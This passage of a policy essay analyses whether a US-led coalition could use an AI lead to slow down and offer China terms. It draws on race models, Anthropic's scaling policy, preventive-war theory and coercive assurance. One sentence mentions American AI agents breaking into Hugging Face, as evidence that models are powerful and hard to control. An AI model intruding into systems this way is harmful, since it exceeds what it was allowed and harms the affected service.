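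A large enough lead can still overcome any amount of hostility. The paper caps e at 1, so the leader can choose complete safety whenever Δ is at least 1. A Δ of 1 equals everything a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. Suppose a fully careful project would take ten months longer than a reckless one. A two-month lead is then a Δ of 0.2, and a ten-month lead is enough for complete safety. But MIRI's treaty authors think that making superintelligence safe could take decades. If it took 20 years, a two-year lead would be a Δ of only 0.1. People who disagree about whether two years is a comfortable lead may be disagreeing about how long the safety work will take.

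### Luck and secrecy

In this model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the outcome. A state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × gap)), where the gap is its score minus its rival's and m measures how decisive a small advantage is. With a gap of 0.2, the leading state wins 73 per cent of the time if m is 5 and 88 per cent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety again approaches Δ/e.

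Risk usually rises with m. When m is low, luck matters a great deal, and a state gains little by cutting corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this pattern in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the Americans knew much better what a bomb would take, and they spent heavily on it and gave safety less attention. If automated AI research makes progress fast and predictable, states may become least careful at about the time Aschenbrenner wants the leader to slow down.

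Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, which makes a race safer, but those who learn that they are close cut corners to win. In the paper's main simulation, public knowledge of capabilities was riskier than secrecy only when m was above about 6. A large lead therefore reduces competition most when both sides know about it, but neither Washington nor Beijing can currently measure it well.

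In another model, from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is only moderately hostile or not very capable leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. But when hostility is high, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the work by Stafford and colleagues. This is probably because a follower that dreads losing and has little hope of winning by careful work has less reason to avoid risks. The result conflicts with the simple formula, in which a larger Δ never does harm.

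Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. A state that is less worried about disaster takes more risks, and its rival then becomes less careful too. They assume that democracies worry more than autocracies, because democracies tend to try harder to avoid casualties in war. If they are right, an American government would be less careful in a race against China than in one against another democracy. This supports Anthropic's complaint about close Chinese competition, although evidence about soldiers' lives may not carry over to AI accidents.

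The two race models, by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, leave out much of what a real leader would have to decide. They take the lead and the hostility as given, so they cannot show whether chip controls increase hostility, or by how much. They also assume that each side knows how much risk it is taking, whereas a real government might not believe in the danger at all. The leader in these models can use a spare lead only to improve safety, but a real country could also use it to make money, gain military power or get further ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that their model leaves out agreements between the rivals, spying, and the option to stay out of the race.

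### What governments have done when ahead

The Manhattan Project is a case of a leader whose main rival dropped out. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. The United States was still fighting Japan, though, so it had other reasons to hurry.

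In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 American officials had learned that the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the case to show how a mistaken fear of being behind can speed up a race. But the United States kept building even after it learned that it was ahead, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles. Some of that growth was probably already under way in 1961, since missile programmes take years. In later arms talks the United States also declined to give up its lead in missiles with several warheads.

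These cases suggest that a government does not slow down merely because it is ahead. They are weaker evidence about AI, because nobody feared the missiles would act on their own. A government frightened of its own AI might behave differently.

### What AI companies have promised and done

Anthropic has made the clearest written promise to use a lead to slow down. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks first published in 2023, originally promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led a rewrite of the policy, admits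 in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to think the company had committed to pausing even if others didn't, and he holds Anthropic responsible for that impression.

The new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, makes pausing depend on the competition. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one, it will delay development and release. The delay ends when Anthropic has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or when it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

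In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic counts AI as "highly capable" if it could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably because of automated research. The rule is therefore meant to apply at about the same time that Aschenbrenner would use a lead.

Under another rule, if Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risks, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. Neither rule requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The case for a national lead rests on the same reasoning.

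Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, accept that the problem is real. The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare its models dangerous, since doing so could have triggered a pause. Williams and Freund prefer honesty about this to a promise the company would not keep, but they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

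The February rule is also hard to apply. It doesn't define a significant lead in months, and Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant. To be sure of its lead, Anthropic would need to know about its competitors' unreleased models. "Competitor" also covers American companies. If China were two years behind and OpenAI two weeks behind, the rule would not require Anthropic to wait.

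Anthropic made explicit in April 2026 that it can still pause when the policy does not require it. It did so after the July hacks, when OpenAI also paused training.

The pauses count against the view that companies can slow down only with a large lead over China, since China was months behind at the time. They also went further than Anthropic's written rules suggested. But the companies paused because they feared another accident, and their lead over China seems to have had little to do with it. Because both companies stopped, neither gave the other much chance to get ahead. Stopping for a year over a danger that had not yet harmed anyone would be a far greater sacrifice, and no leading company has done that.

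### Competitors at home

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety depends on how far it is ahead of the second-place team, wherever that team is. This lead is usually smaller when there are more teams. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, everyone knows them, and e is 1, the average chance of disaster is 70 per cent with two teams and 85 per cent with five.

The paper uses the same level of hostility, e, for every pair of teams, but the calculation also works with a different level for each rival. Suppose the leading American company is 0.6 ahead of the best Chinese company, with an e of 0.8, and 0.1 ahead of another American company, with an e of 0.4. Its lead over the Chinese company would allow a safety level of 0.75, but its lead over the American one would allow only 0.25. The leader has to accept the lower figure or risk losing, so doubling its lead over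 the Chinese company would not make it any safer.

The US government could remove this pressure by holding every American company to the same rules. Amodei wants it to use a mixture of industry standards and regulation, and in September 2026 he also asked the companies to agree on limits. In January of that year, he wrote that American policymakers had largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation. He blamed this on the trillions of dollars a year that AI could earn.

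The Trump administration has only a voluntary framework, but it showed that it can hold a company back when it took two Anthropic models off the market. A larger lead over China would weaken one common objection to using that power more widely. It would not weaken the commercial objections and might strengthen them, because a larger lead would make American AI companies more valuable. Nobody in Washington could tell Qian how large a lead would be enough, so opponents of a slowdown can always ask for a few more months.

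### Slowing down alone or offering limits

A government that slows down alone can choose when to stop and restart, and it needs no inspectors or consent from its rival. If it signs binding limits, it has to offer something the rival will accept and keep to the limits even when it would rather go faster. Amodei's buffer requires only that democracies slow themselves down. Aschenbrenner wants the leader to slow itself down and later offer China a deal.

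Armstrong and colleagues' model shows why a leader might build a lead and never negotiate. In the starting case, where Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.4, the leader expects 0.5 points and the follower 0.3. If both agreed to complete safety and kept their word, the leader would still win, and both would double their points, to 1 for the leader and 0.6 for the follower. They would need inspections, because the follower could cheat by cutting its safety to just under 0.8. It would then win the race and expect almost 0.8 points.

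If the lead doubles to 0.4 while e stays the same, the leader can choose complete safety on its own. It already gets its full point, so an agreement adds nothing. A lead large enough to let a country slow down alone therefore removes its reason to offer limits.

The result changes in another version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, where the loser's AI tests also contribute to the risk of disaster. Suppose the winner's precautions count for 70 per cent of overall safety and the loser's for 30 per cent. If the winner chooses complete safety and the loser chooses 0.3, overall safety is 0.79. The winner still faces a 21 per cent chance of disaster, which it cannot reduce by being more careful. Both sides also become less careful as the loser's share of the risk grows, since each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions.

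This is closer to the position of the United States, because an accident in a Chinese laboratory could harm Americans no matter how far behind the laboratory was. A leader in that position has a selfish reason to offer terms even when it is sure to win. But it would want the follower to take precautions and might see no need to accept limits on itself.

*The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models one bargain of this kind. The follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous type of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. The pact needs no outside enforcement as long as each side does better by keeping it. But when being ahead is very valuable, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two sides is within a certain range. A country that keeps widening its lead before offering a bargain could move out of that range.

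## Would China accept terms, race harder or act first?

Aschenbrenner would make his offer to China once the United States was clearly going to win. Before then, Chinese leaders would have months or years to see the lead growing and respond. They could wait and hope for good terms, or put more money and chips into their own AI. They could also try to stop the American programme by sabotage, by threatening war, or by moving against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips.

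### Why a declining country may not wait

War is so destructive that two governments should always be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) seeks to explain why they sometimes fail. One reason is that governments hide their real strength or determination to get a better deal. Another is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to war, but one will later have the power and motive to break it, and no higher authority can enforce it.

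Fearon uses the commitment problem to explain preventive war. A rising country and its declining rival would both gladly agree that the rising country won't exploit its strength later. But the declining country has little reason to trust that the promise will hold once the balance has shifted, so it may fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

In Fearon's model, a state that is falling behind fears the peace it would have to accept from a stronger rival, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, but it would have gained great bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil. Good intentions don't remove the problem, because the stronger side will be tempted to ask for more, whatever it wanted at the start.

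### A worked example

Suppose that everything the United States and China disagree about is worth 100 points, and that each side would lose 4 points by fighting, whoever won. Suppose also that China would have a 40 per cent chance of prevailing now and a 5 per cent chance once the coalition has built its lead.

- Acting now is worth 0.40 × 100 − 4 = 36 to China.
- Acting later is worth 0.05 × 100 − 4 = 1.

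China therefore waits only if it trusts a promise of at least 36 points later. But by then the coalition could expect 95 − 4 = 91 points from a conflict, so it would not settle for less, and the most it can credibly promise China is 9. The coalition could sincerely offer 40, but it would later do better by breaking the promise, and Chinese leaders can foresee this. China might get even less than 9, because in Fearon's model the stronger side makes the demands and leaves the other with only what it could get by fighting, which here is 1.

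Robert Powell's general rule in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the value of a conflict to the coalition rises from 56 to 91, a shift of 35, while peace saves only 8. With the same saving, a deal becomes possible if China's chance of prevailing falls by no more than 8 percentage points.

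| Case | China's chance now | China's chance later | Cost to each side | Value to China of acting now | Most the coalition can credibly promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% | 5% | 4 | 36 | 9 |
| China already weak | 10% | 5% | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Lead changes little | 40% | 35% | 4 | 36 | 39 |
| Conflict costs more | 40% | 5% | 20 | 20 | 25 |

China has a reason to wait in the last three cases, provided the coalition promises enough. Building a lead first works best when China is already weak. China then needs a promise of only 6 points, and the coalition does better by keeping that promise, because it would have 94 points instead of the 91 it could expect from a conflict. Someone who thinks the American advantage in chips has almost settled the contest therefore has less reason to worry about a Chinese attack than someone who thinks the contest is close.

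A slow decline in China's chance of success would also make it easier to persuade China to wait. If that chance fell by five percentage points a year, the coalition could make up for each year's loss with chips, trade or medicines delivered during that year. China would not have to trust any promise about the distant future, because it could still act the following year if the deliveries stopped. After seven years its chance would have fallen from 40 to 5 per cent, and the coalition would have compensated it for all 35 points.

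If automated AI research compressed the whole 36-point decline into one year, the coalition's promises about the future could cover only 9 points, and it would have to deliver the other 27 points' worth within that year. Aschenbrenner's case for a lead is strongest when progress is very fast, but that is also when China has the most reason to act before the lead is complete.

### If China does not see the shift coming

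A government that expects its chances to stay at 40 per cent has no reason to attack preventively. Secrecy could therefore let the coalition build its lead unnoticed, but it could also lead China to attack a project it had misjudged. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Nuno Monteiro describes work with Alexandre Debs arguing that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in military strength, and seldom from economic growth. If rivals could see every such investment, a government would know that a big one would bring an attack, and it would not make it. Preventive war therefore requires some uncertainty about what the other side is building.

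The theory fits AI imperfectly. American companies make most of the investment, and they do it for profit. A threat from Beijing that would make a government cancel a weapons programme might not make Microsoft cancel a data centre.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays for the University of Pennsylvania and RAND (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer, because both sides would know what to expect. This would prevent some mistakes, but in Fearon's model the two sides already agree about the coming shift in power, and the weaker one fights because it knows what is coming. Openness would therefore do less to reassure a side that could see it was losing ground.

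### How often the fear of decline has led to war

Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who believed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing military power, though they did not necessarily expect Russia to attack. A stronger Russia could have pursued its aims in the Balkans more aggressively and endangered Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

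Yet German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that their fear of decline did not cause the war by itself, but made them much more willing to risk one. He also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who finds that preventive motives are rarely enough on their own to cause a war. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains that the theory is hard to test because it depends on what leaders expected, while most data record only how strong countries actually were.

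If China follows this pattern, it is less likely to launch a surprise attack in a calm period than to take risks in a crisis, perhaps over Taiwan, that it would once have avoided.

### Nuclear weapons and cheap attacks

The 5 per cent in the example assumes that a lead in AI would leave China almost helpless. Fearon doubts this in his essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make the Kim family give up its nuclear weapons.

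Fearon compares a war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if its army is weaker. China probably cares more about the survival of its government than the United States cares about replacing it.

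To escape this logic, the leading country would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of China's weapons or an almost perfect defence. A first strike would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. China could make it harder by using decoys, hiding submarines in a large lake, or even smuggling bombs into the leading country. Fearon admits that he has no answer if AI could control the minds of a country's leaders, but he considers this fanciful.

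If he is right, the third row of the table is closer to reality than the first. In that row, China's chances fall only a little, so it has little reason to attack, but it can also refuse bad terms. Acting later would still be worth 31 points to China, so the coalition would have to offer terms worth at least that much. If nuclear weapons keep Beijing calm while the lead grows, we should not also expect the lead to make Beijing give in.

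China could also respond by building more nuclear weapons as well as more data centres. Fearon expects a country to expand its arsenal, or to adopt more dangerous ways of controlling its weapons, if AI begins to threaten its ability to retaliate. American missile defence seems to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that such defences cannot stop.

Nuclear weapons make war more destructive, which gives China another reason to wait, but they do less to deter secret attacks. Suppose each side would lose 40 points in a war, so that starting one now would be worth nothing to China. Suppose also that China would be left with nothing once the lead was complete, and that sabotage would lose China 1 point but have a one-in-five chance of preserving its present share of 40. Sabotage would then be worth 0.2 × 40 − 1 = 7 points.

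This leaves out retaliation. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection, explains why the threat of it may not be enough. An attacker who expects to stay hidden is hard to deter. Threatening to damage China's AI projects in return might not deter it either, because a country that is losing the race may welcome damage to both sides' projects. Better defences would make success less likely, but when an attack takes few enough resources, even a small chance of success may justify trying.

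The advantage of surprise can make an agreement still harder to keep. If China had a 45 per cent chance of winning by striking first but only 35 per cent if the coalition struck first, striking first would be worth 10 points. With the original losses from war, peace saves the two sides only 8 points in total. By Fearon's formula, no division of the 100 points would then satisfy both, because at least one side would always do better by attacking. Fearon considers this extreme case unlikely. In 1914 European governments believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years.

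### How Beijing has responded to pressure

So far China has concentrated on making American chips unnecessary. In April 2018 the United States cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from American technology. Allen reports that Xi and other leaders treated this as a turning point and used it to justify pursuing self-reliance. The central government told local governments to "do everything in their power" to promote the chip industry. Pony Ma, chairman of the technology company Tencent, said the incident showed that even China's advanced mobile payments depended on chips and operating systems.

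The effort grew after the wider controls of 2022 and 2023. Chan compares it to the Manhattan Project and notes that China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome foreign restrictions. Chinese companies supplied nearly 41 per cent of the country's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90 per cent of the market before 2023. Some of this change reflects Chinese progress, but the controls also took Nvidia's best products off the Chinese market. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet machines that China cannot buy, though commercial use is probably years away.

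Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI for now but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run. Allen doubts that determination is enough, citing a 2024 Bernstein Research analysis that found progress in each part of the industry depended mainly on the market and how difficult the technology was. Anthropic also sees little evidence that China's efforts threaten the American lead, and points out that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls.

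Allen is surely right that no change in American policy would now persuade China to stop. He imagines the United States selling China its nuclear submarines without restriction. China would buy them, copy them, and keep supporting its own shipyards, because it would never expect the sales to last. An American offer of chips in return for limits on AI would face the same commitment problem. Beijing has already seen Washington cut off supplies, so it would discount the offer.

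Beijing's handling of the H200 fits this view. Chinese officials steered companies towards domestic chips, giving up computing power that would have helped Chinese laboratories immediately so that China would depend less on the United States later. A government that expected the next few months to be decisive would probably have taken every chip it could get.

China has also used its own control over supplies. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) describes China's restrictions on critical minerals and rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, as retaliation for American technology controls. The example is imperfect, because China announced the rare-earth restrictions of April 2025 during a dispute over tariffs. It announced much broader restrictions that October, then suspended them the next month as part of a trade truce. China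 used its strongest economic weapon to get a deal, which suggests that it will bargain when it has something to withhold. A coalition that removed this leverage, for example by building its own rare-earth industry, might find China easier to pressure but would also give it more reason to fear decline.

### The terms China has proposed

In July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its plan for technological dominance, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. His government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. It called for cooperation on safety, shared infrastructure and help for developing countries, and gave the United Nations a central role, but it did not propose a limit on how powerful AI could become.

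The plan would have China help write the rules from the start, whereas Amodei's coalition would admit China only after it had met standards written by democracies. The hostile remarks by the Global Times and Victor Gao suggest that Beijing would refuse to join on those terms. Such statements are partly for show, and even a government ready to compromise would have good reason to sound unyielding before negotiating, but they match what Beijing has done about chips.

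China has also taken part in practical work on safety. An attendee wrote in The Cairo Review that China presented a network of AI safety organisations at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and that the network was doing advanced work on testing models. He blames American controls for blocking progress towards an international safety regime. Yet the two governments opened their AI dialogue in September 2026 with the controls still in place. China therefore seems willing to discuss shared dangers under pressure, even if it would refuse an agreement that made its inferior position permanent.

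### Does Beijing believe in a race to superintelligence?

According to Chan, Chinese policymakers put adoption ahead of AGI. They see particular promise in robots and other physical machines, where China's factories give it an advantage. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about AGI, but a company's ambitions are weak evidence of national policy, just as OpenAI's plans would be weak evidence of US policy.

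According to a 2025 Cairo Review article, officials in Beijing knew about the American theory of a decisive AI advantage but had probably not thought through its implications. Ó hÉigeartaigh, too, found little evidence that China was racing to superintelligence.

Anthropic describes the Communist Party as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. It cites tens of billions of dollars of spending on AI and chips, and military strategists who hope AI will help China's armed forces catch up with and then overtake America's. China's forces already use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This is good evidence that China takes military AI seriously, but a government can want better drones and a strong AI industry without believing that one laboratory will soon build a system that determines the balance of power.

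Chinese opinion could change quickly. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had set up an automatic Gatling gun. One analyst does not speak for the leadership, but the remark shows how a single American model can make the AI gap feel like a military threat.

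In the worked example, a change of belief is enough to create the danger. Leaders who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy might put China's future chances at 35 per cent and would have little reason to act. If they became convinced that a lead was decisive, they might immediately lower the figure to 5 per cent, even though American AI had not improved. Mueller likewise argues that real governments' beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than its capabilities.

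This creates a timing problem for lead first. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on Chinese leaders believing that they have lost, since otherwise they have no reason to accept his terms. But if they believe this while they can still stop the American programme, they have a reason to attack instead. American officials who announce that the winner of the race will take everything may be persuading Beijing of this too early.

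The Cairo Review warns that China might then consider cyberattacks or strikes on American data centres. If Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI and using Taiwanese chips, they might also take action against Taiwan that they would not otherwise consider. The essay offers no evidence that Beijing has such a plan. An attack on Taiwan would cut China off from TSMC's factories and risk war with the United States, so it would make sense only if Chinese leaders thought waiting was worse.

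Mueller suggests that China might respond more calmly, letting American companies pay for the breakthrough, stealing or copying the results, and relying on its own industries to put them to better use. Attacking the companies would destroy the work that China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Waiting to copy fits China's emphasis on adoption, but it depends on China being able to catch up after the American companies have succeeded. If automated research made their lead grow month by month, waiting would look less and less safe.

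Believing that superintelligence was uncontrollable would affect Chinese leaders differently from believing that it was decisive. In the KU Leuven model of a two-player race, a follower that becomes more afraid of catastrophe stops sprinting. Chinese leaders who feared losing control of their own AI would have a reason to accept limits, and could worry less about losing a prize that nobody could safely use. But the evidence that frightened them might also impress them. A briefing on how American AI agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, shows that the models are powerful as well as hard to control.

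### What simulations suggest

RAND has tried to learn how governments might behave in a crisis by having people role-play imagined ones. In its Day After AGI exercises, participants play senior American officials in what RAND describes as simulated meetings of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee. A player acting as National Security Advisor leads the discussion, the officials' staffs present possible responses, and the group recommends one to the president. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, each lasting about two hours.

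RAND ran Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to the present subject, six times. Players first learn from American intelligence that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learn that a leading American company claims to have reached AGI already and wants government support (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*).

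The players' responses depended on what they thought AGI would do. Those who believed that the first country to get it would have a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, and some would consider steps that could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China or speed up American work, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Many wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a claim of AGI was true and whether the advantage would last.

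These results support Mueller's point about beliefs, but they are little direct evidence about China. Everyone played an American, and the organisers decided in advance what China had done. The report summarises the discussions without giving the number of players who favoured each option, so readers cannot tell how common the aggressive responses were. Chinese officials might react similarly to news of an American breakthrough, but that is a guess about a different political system, based on people who knew they were playing a game.

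Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the long-term development of AI, covers more of the contest, because teams represent rival governments and companies and respond to one another. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a review of 43 games by their organisers, reports that races were destabilising and that players often reached international agreements, which were often hard to sustain. The paper relies on the organisers' experience of running the games. They also wrote the rules, which have players assume that AI can transform the world, and Chinese leaders may not believe this.

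## Would promises made by a dominant coalition be believed?

Suppose China does not attack while the coalition pulls ahead, and the coalition then makes the offer Aschenbrenner describes. By then Chinese leaders would know that the coalition could hurt them, but they would have to judge whether it would leave them alone if they accepted.

A robber who demands a wallet at gunpoint is also promising not to shoot if the victim hands it over. The political scientist Reid Pauly calls this promise coercive assurance in *When Do Threats Work?* (2025), the introduction to his book *The Art of Coercion*. Victims who expect to be shot either way may as well fight. Pauly thinks governments neglect assurance. American national security strategies since 1987 contain on average thirteen times as many threats as assurances. American threats have worked only 18 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the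 method of counting. This low success rate doesn't prove that threats failed for lack of assurance, since governments tend to threaten the opponents who are hardest to move.

Pauly's main claim is that actions that strengthen a state's threats tend to weaken its promises. He calls this the assurance dilemma, and a decisive lead would make it severe. A coalition able to find and sink China's submarines could credibly threaten to do so, but it would still have that ability after China complied. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, agree and conclude that powerful states need a reputation for restraint. They tested the idea by asking Americans about an imagined dispute with China, which is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would judge an American promise.

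In the book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly applies the theory to Japan in 1941. The United States supplied about 80 per cent of Japan's oil and cut it off to stop Japanese expansion. When Japan offered concessions in late August, President Roosevelt added two conditions. In November, when Japan was ready to concede more, he added ten demands. Japanese leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and attacked a country they knew to be stronger. Pauly grants that no theory of coercion can fully explain a war begun by a fanatical and militaristic government.

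The American chip controls have a similar weakness as leverage. Amodei would keep them whatever China agreed to in the present talks. That is reasonable if the aim is only to slow China down. But by the time the coalition wanted to trade them for concessions, Chinese leaders would have learned over years that nothing they were likely to offer would get the controls lifted.

### Leaving China alone or changing it

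Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference would allow the Chinese Communist Party to lose the AI race and still govern. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, also wanted autocracies to change. He wrote that once democracies controlled the most powerful AI, they might offer people in autocracies information and AI services that their governments could not block. He imagined everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. The result, he wrote, might be an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently dominant. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the Chinese Communist Party has studied that collapse ever since to avoid the same fate.

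Amodei distinguished this from propaganda, which he thought democracies probably would not need because they would only have to counter attacks and let information flow freely. The distinction matters to liberals, but a ruling party that treats censorship as part of its security would see little difference.

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that democracies should use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also suggested, without fully committing to this stronger position, that people might no longer accept autocracy after powerful AI, just as feudalism became unworkable with the industrial revolution. That June he was milder, promising coalition members authority over their own affairs as long as they rejected AI-powered repression.

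A Chinese official who read the essays in order could reasonably conclude that the coalition would first ask China to stop competing and later ask the Party to give up power. Anders Corr, who supports Amodei, reads the 2024 plan in much the same way. In *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, he says that China would have to end its aggression towards Taiwan and its other neighbours to receive the benefits of AI, and that the attack on its censorship would follow. China would thus make its concessions before it faced the greatest danger to its government.

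Amodei runs a company and cannot speak for Washington, and the Trump administration has not adopted his plan. His hopes may also be unrealistic. North (2025), commenting on extracts from the 2024 essay, sees no obvious way for Western AI to undermine governments that control the airwaves and people's phones. But this would give Chinese leaders little comfort when the offer came, because they could hardly count on their censors to keep out AI good enough to make them abandon the race.

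Amodei has serious reasons to reject the simplest remedy, which would be to give up the hope of changing China. If AI can make repression permanent, a guarantee of noninterference might protect the Party from its own people forever. Amodei writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression and have no voice in the matter. The two governments would be bargaining over the rights of people neither had consulted. A broad promise would also be hard for a democracy to keep, because its government cannot stop newspapers, exiles or opposition politicians from supporting Chinese dissidents.

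South Africa shows how pressing a government on several issues at once can backfire. According to Pauly, its leaders refused to give up their nuclear programme in the 1970s and 1980s because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues, until Congress passed comprehensive sanctions against apartheid. South Africa built a secret nuclear arsenal. Someone who puts human rights first could still defend the sanctions, since apartheid was a great wrong and South Africa later dismantled the weapons. Pauly attributes the dismantling to the white government's unwillingness to leave the weapons to a Black-majority government. Waiting for a change of government might be more dangerous with AI if an unregulated project could cause a disaster in the meantime.

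Pauly recommends attaching a separate punishment to each demand, so that a country gets some relief when it meets one of them. The coalition could tie its chip controls to AI safety alone and keep separate sanctions on officials responsible for abuses in Xinjiang. It could promise not to use AI to break into Chinese networks or organise a revolt, while remaining free to criticise. This promise would give the Party less than Aschenbrenner's noninterference, but the coalition would be more likely to keep it.

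The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is a precedent for making both kinds of promise in one document. In it, the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other countries promised to respect human rights and to stay out of one another's internal affairs. Soviet leaders wanted its recognition of Europe's borders. Dissidents in the Soviet bloc then used the human rights clauses against their governments, which may give Beijing a reason to refuse a similar text.

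### The record of democratic promises

G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) makes the best argument for trusting a powerful democracy. He compares the settlements that followed the great wars ending in 1815, 1918 and 1945. He argues that a winner can make its position last by joining institutions that limit how it uses its power. Weaker countries then have a say in its decisions and less reason to resist. Democracies are better at committing to such limits because foreigners can follow their debates and lobby their officials, and because one leader cannot easily reverse that commitment.

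After 1945 the United States tied itself to its allies through NATO and new economic institutions. West Germany and Japan, its former enemies, grew rich under its protection. But both had been defeated and occupied, became democracies, and feared the Soviet Union. China would enter negotiations undefeated, with its own nuclear weapons and no greater enemy to fear. Ikenberry's argument also depends on giving the weaker side a say, and none of the lead-first proposals gives China a vote on how the coalition uses its AI.

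Democratic checks can also undermine a promise. After the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson helped design the League of Nations, but the Senate refused to let the United States join.

*Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) uses a more recent case, the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, to show that assurance can work. In the talks, the Obama administration separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy, and new legislation limited Congress's power to block relief. These assurances were enough to get Iran to accept limits on its programme, and international inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to them. But in 2018, less than three years after the deal was made, the Trump administration left it and brought the sanctions back.

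Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, after British and American officials had spent months persuading Muammar Qaddafi that they would not disarm him and then attack. Eight years later, British and American air power helped to overthrow him. North Korean state media have described this as coaxing Libya to disarm and then swallowing it up by force. The Western governments had another reason for the war, Qaddafi's violent suppression of an uprising, but that would do little to reassure Beijing, which sent tanks against protesters in 1989. It would suggest that a country can meet every demand about its weapons and still be attacked over how it treats its own people.

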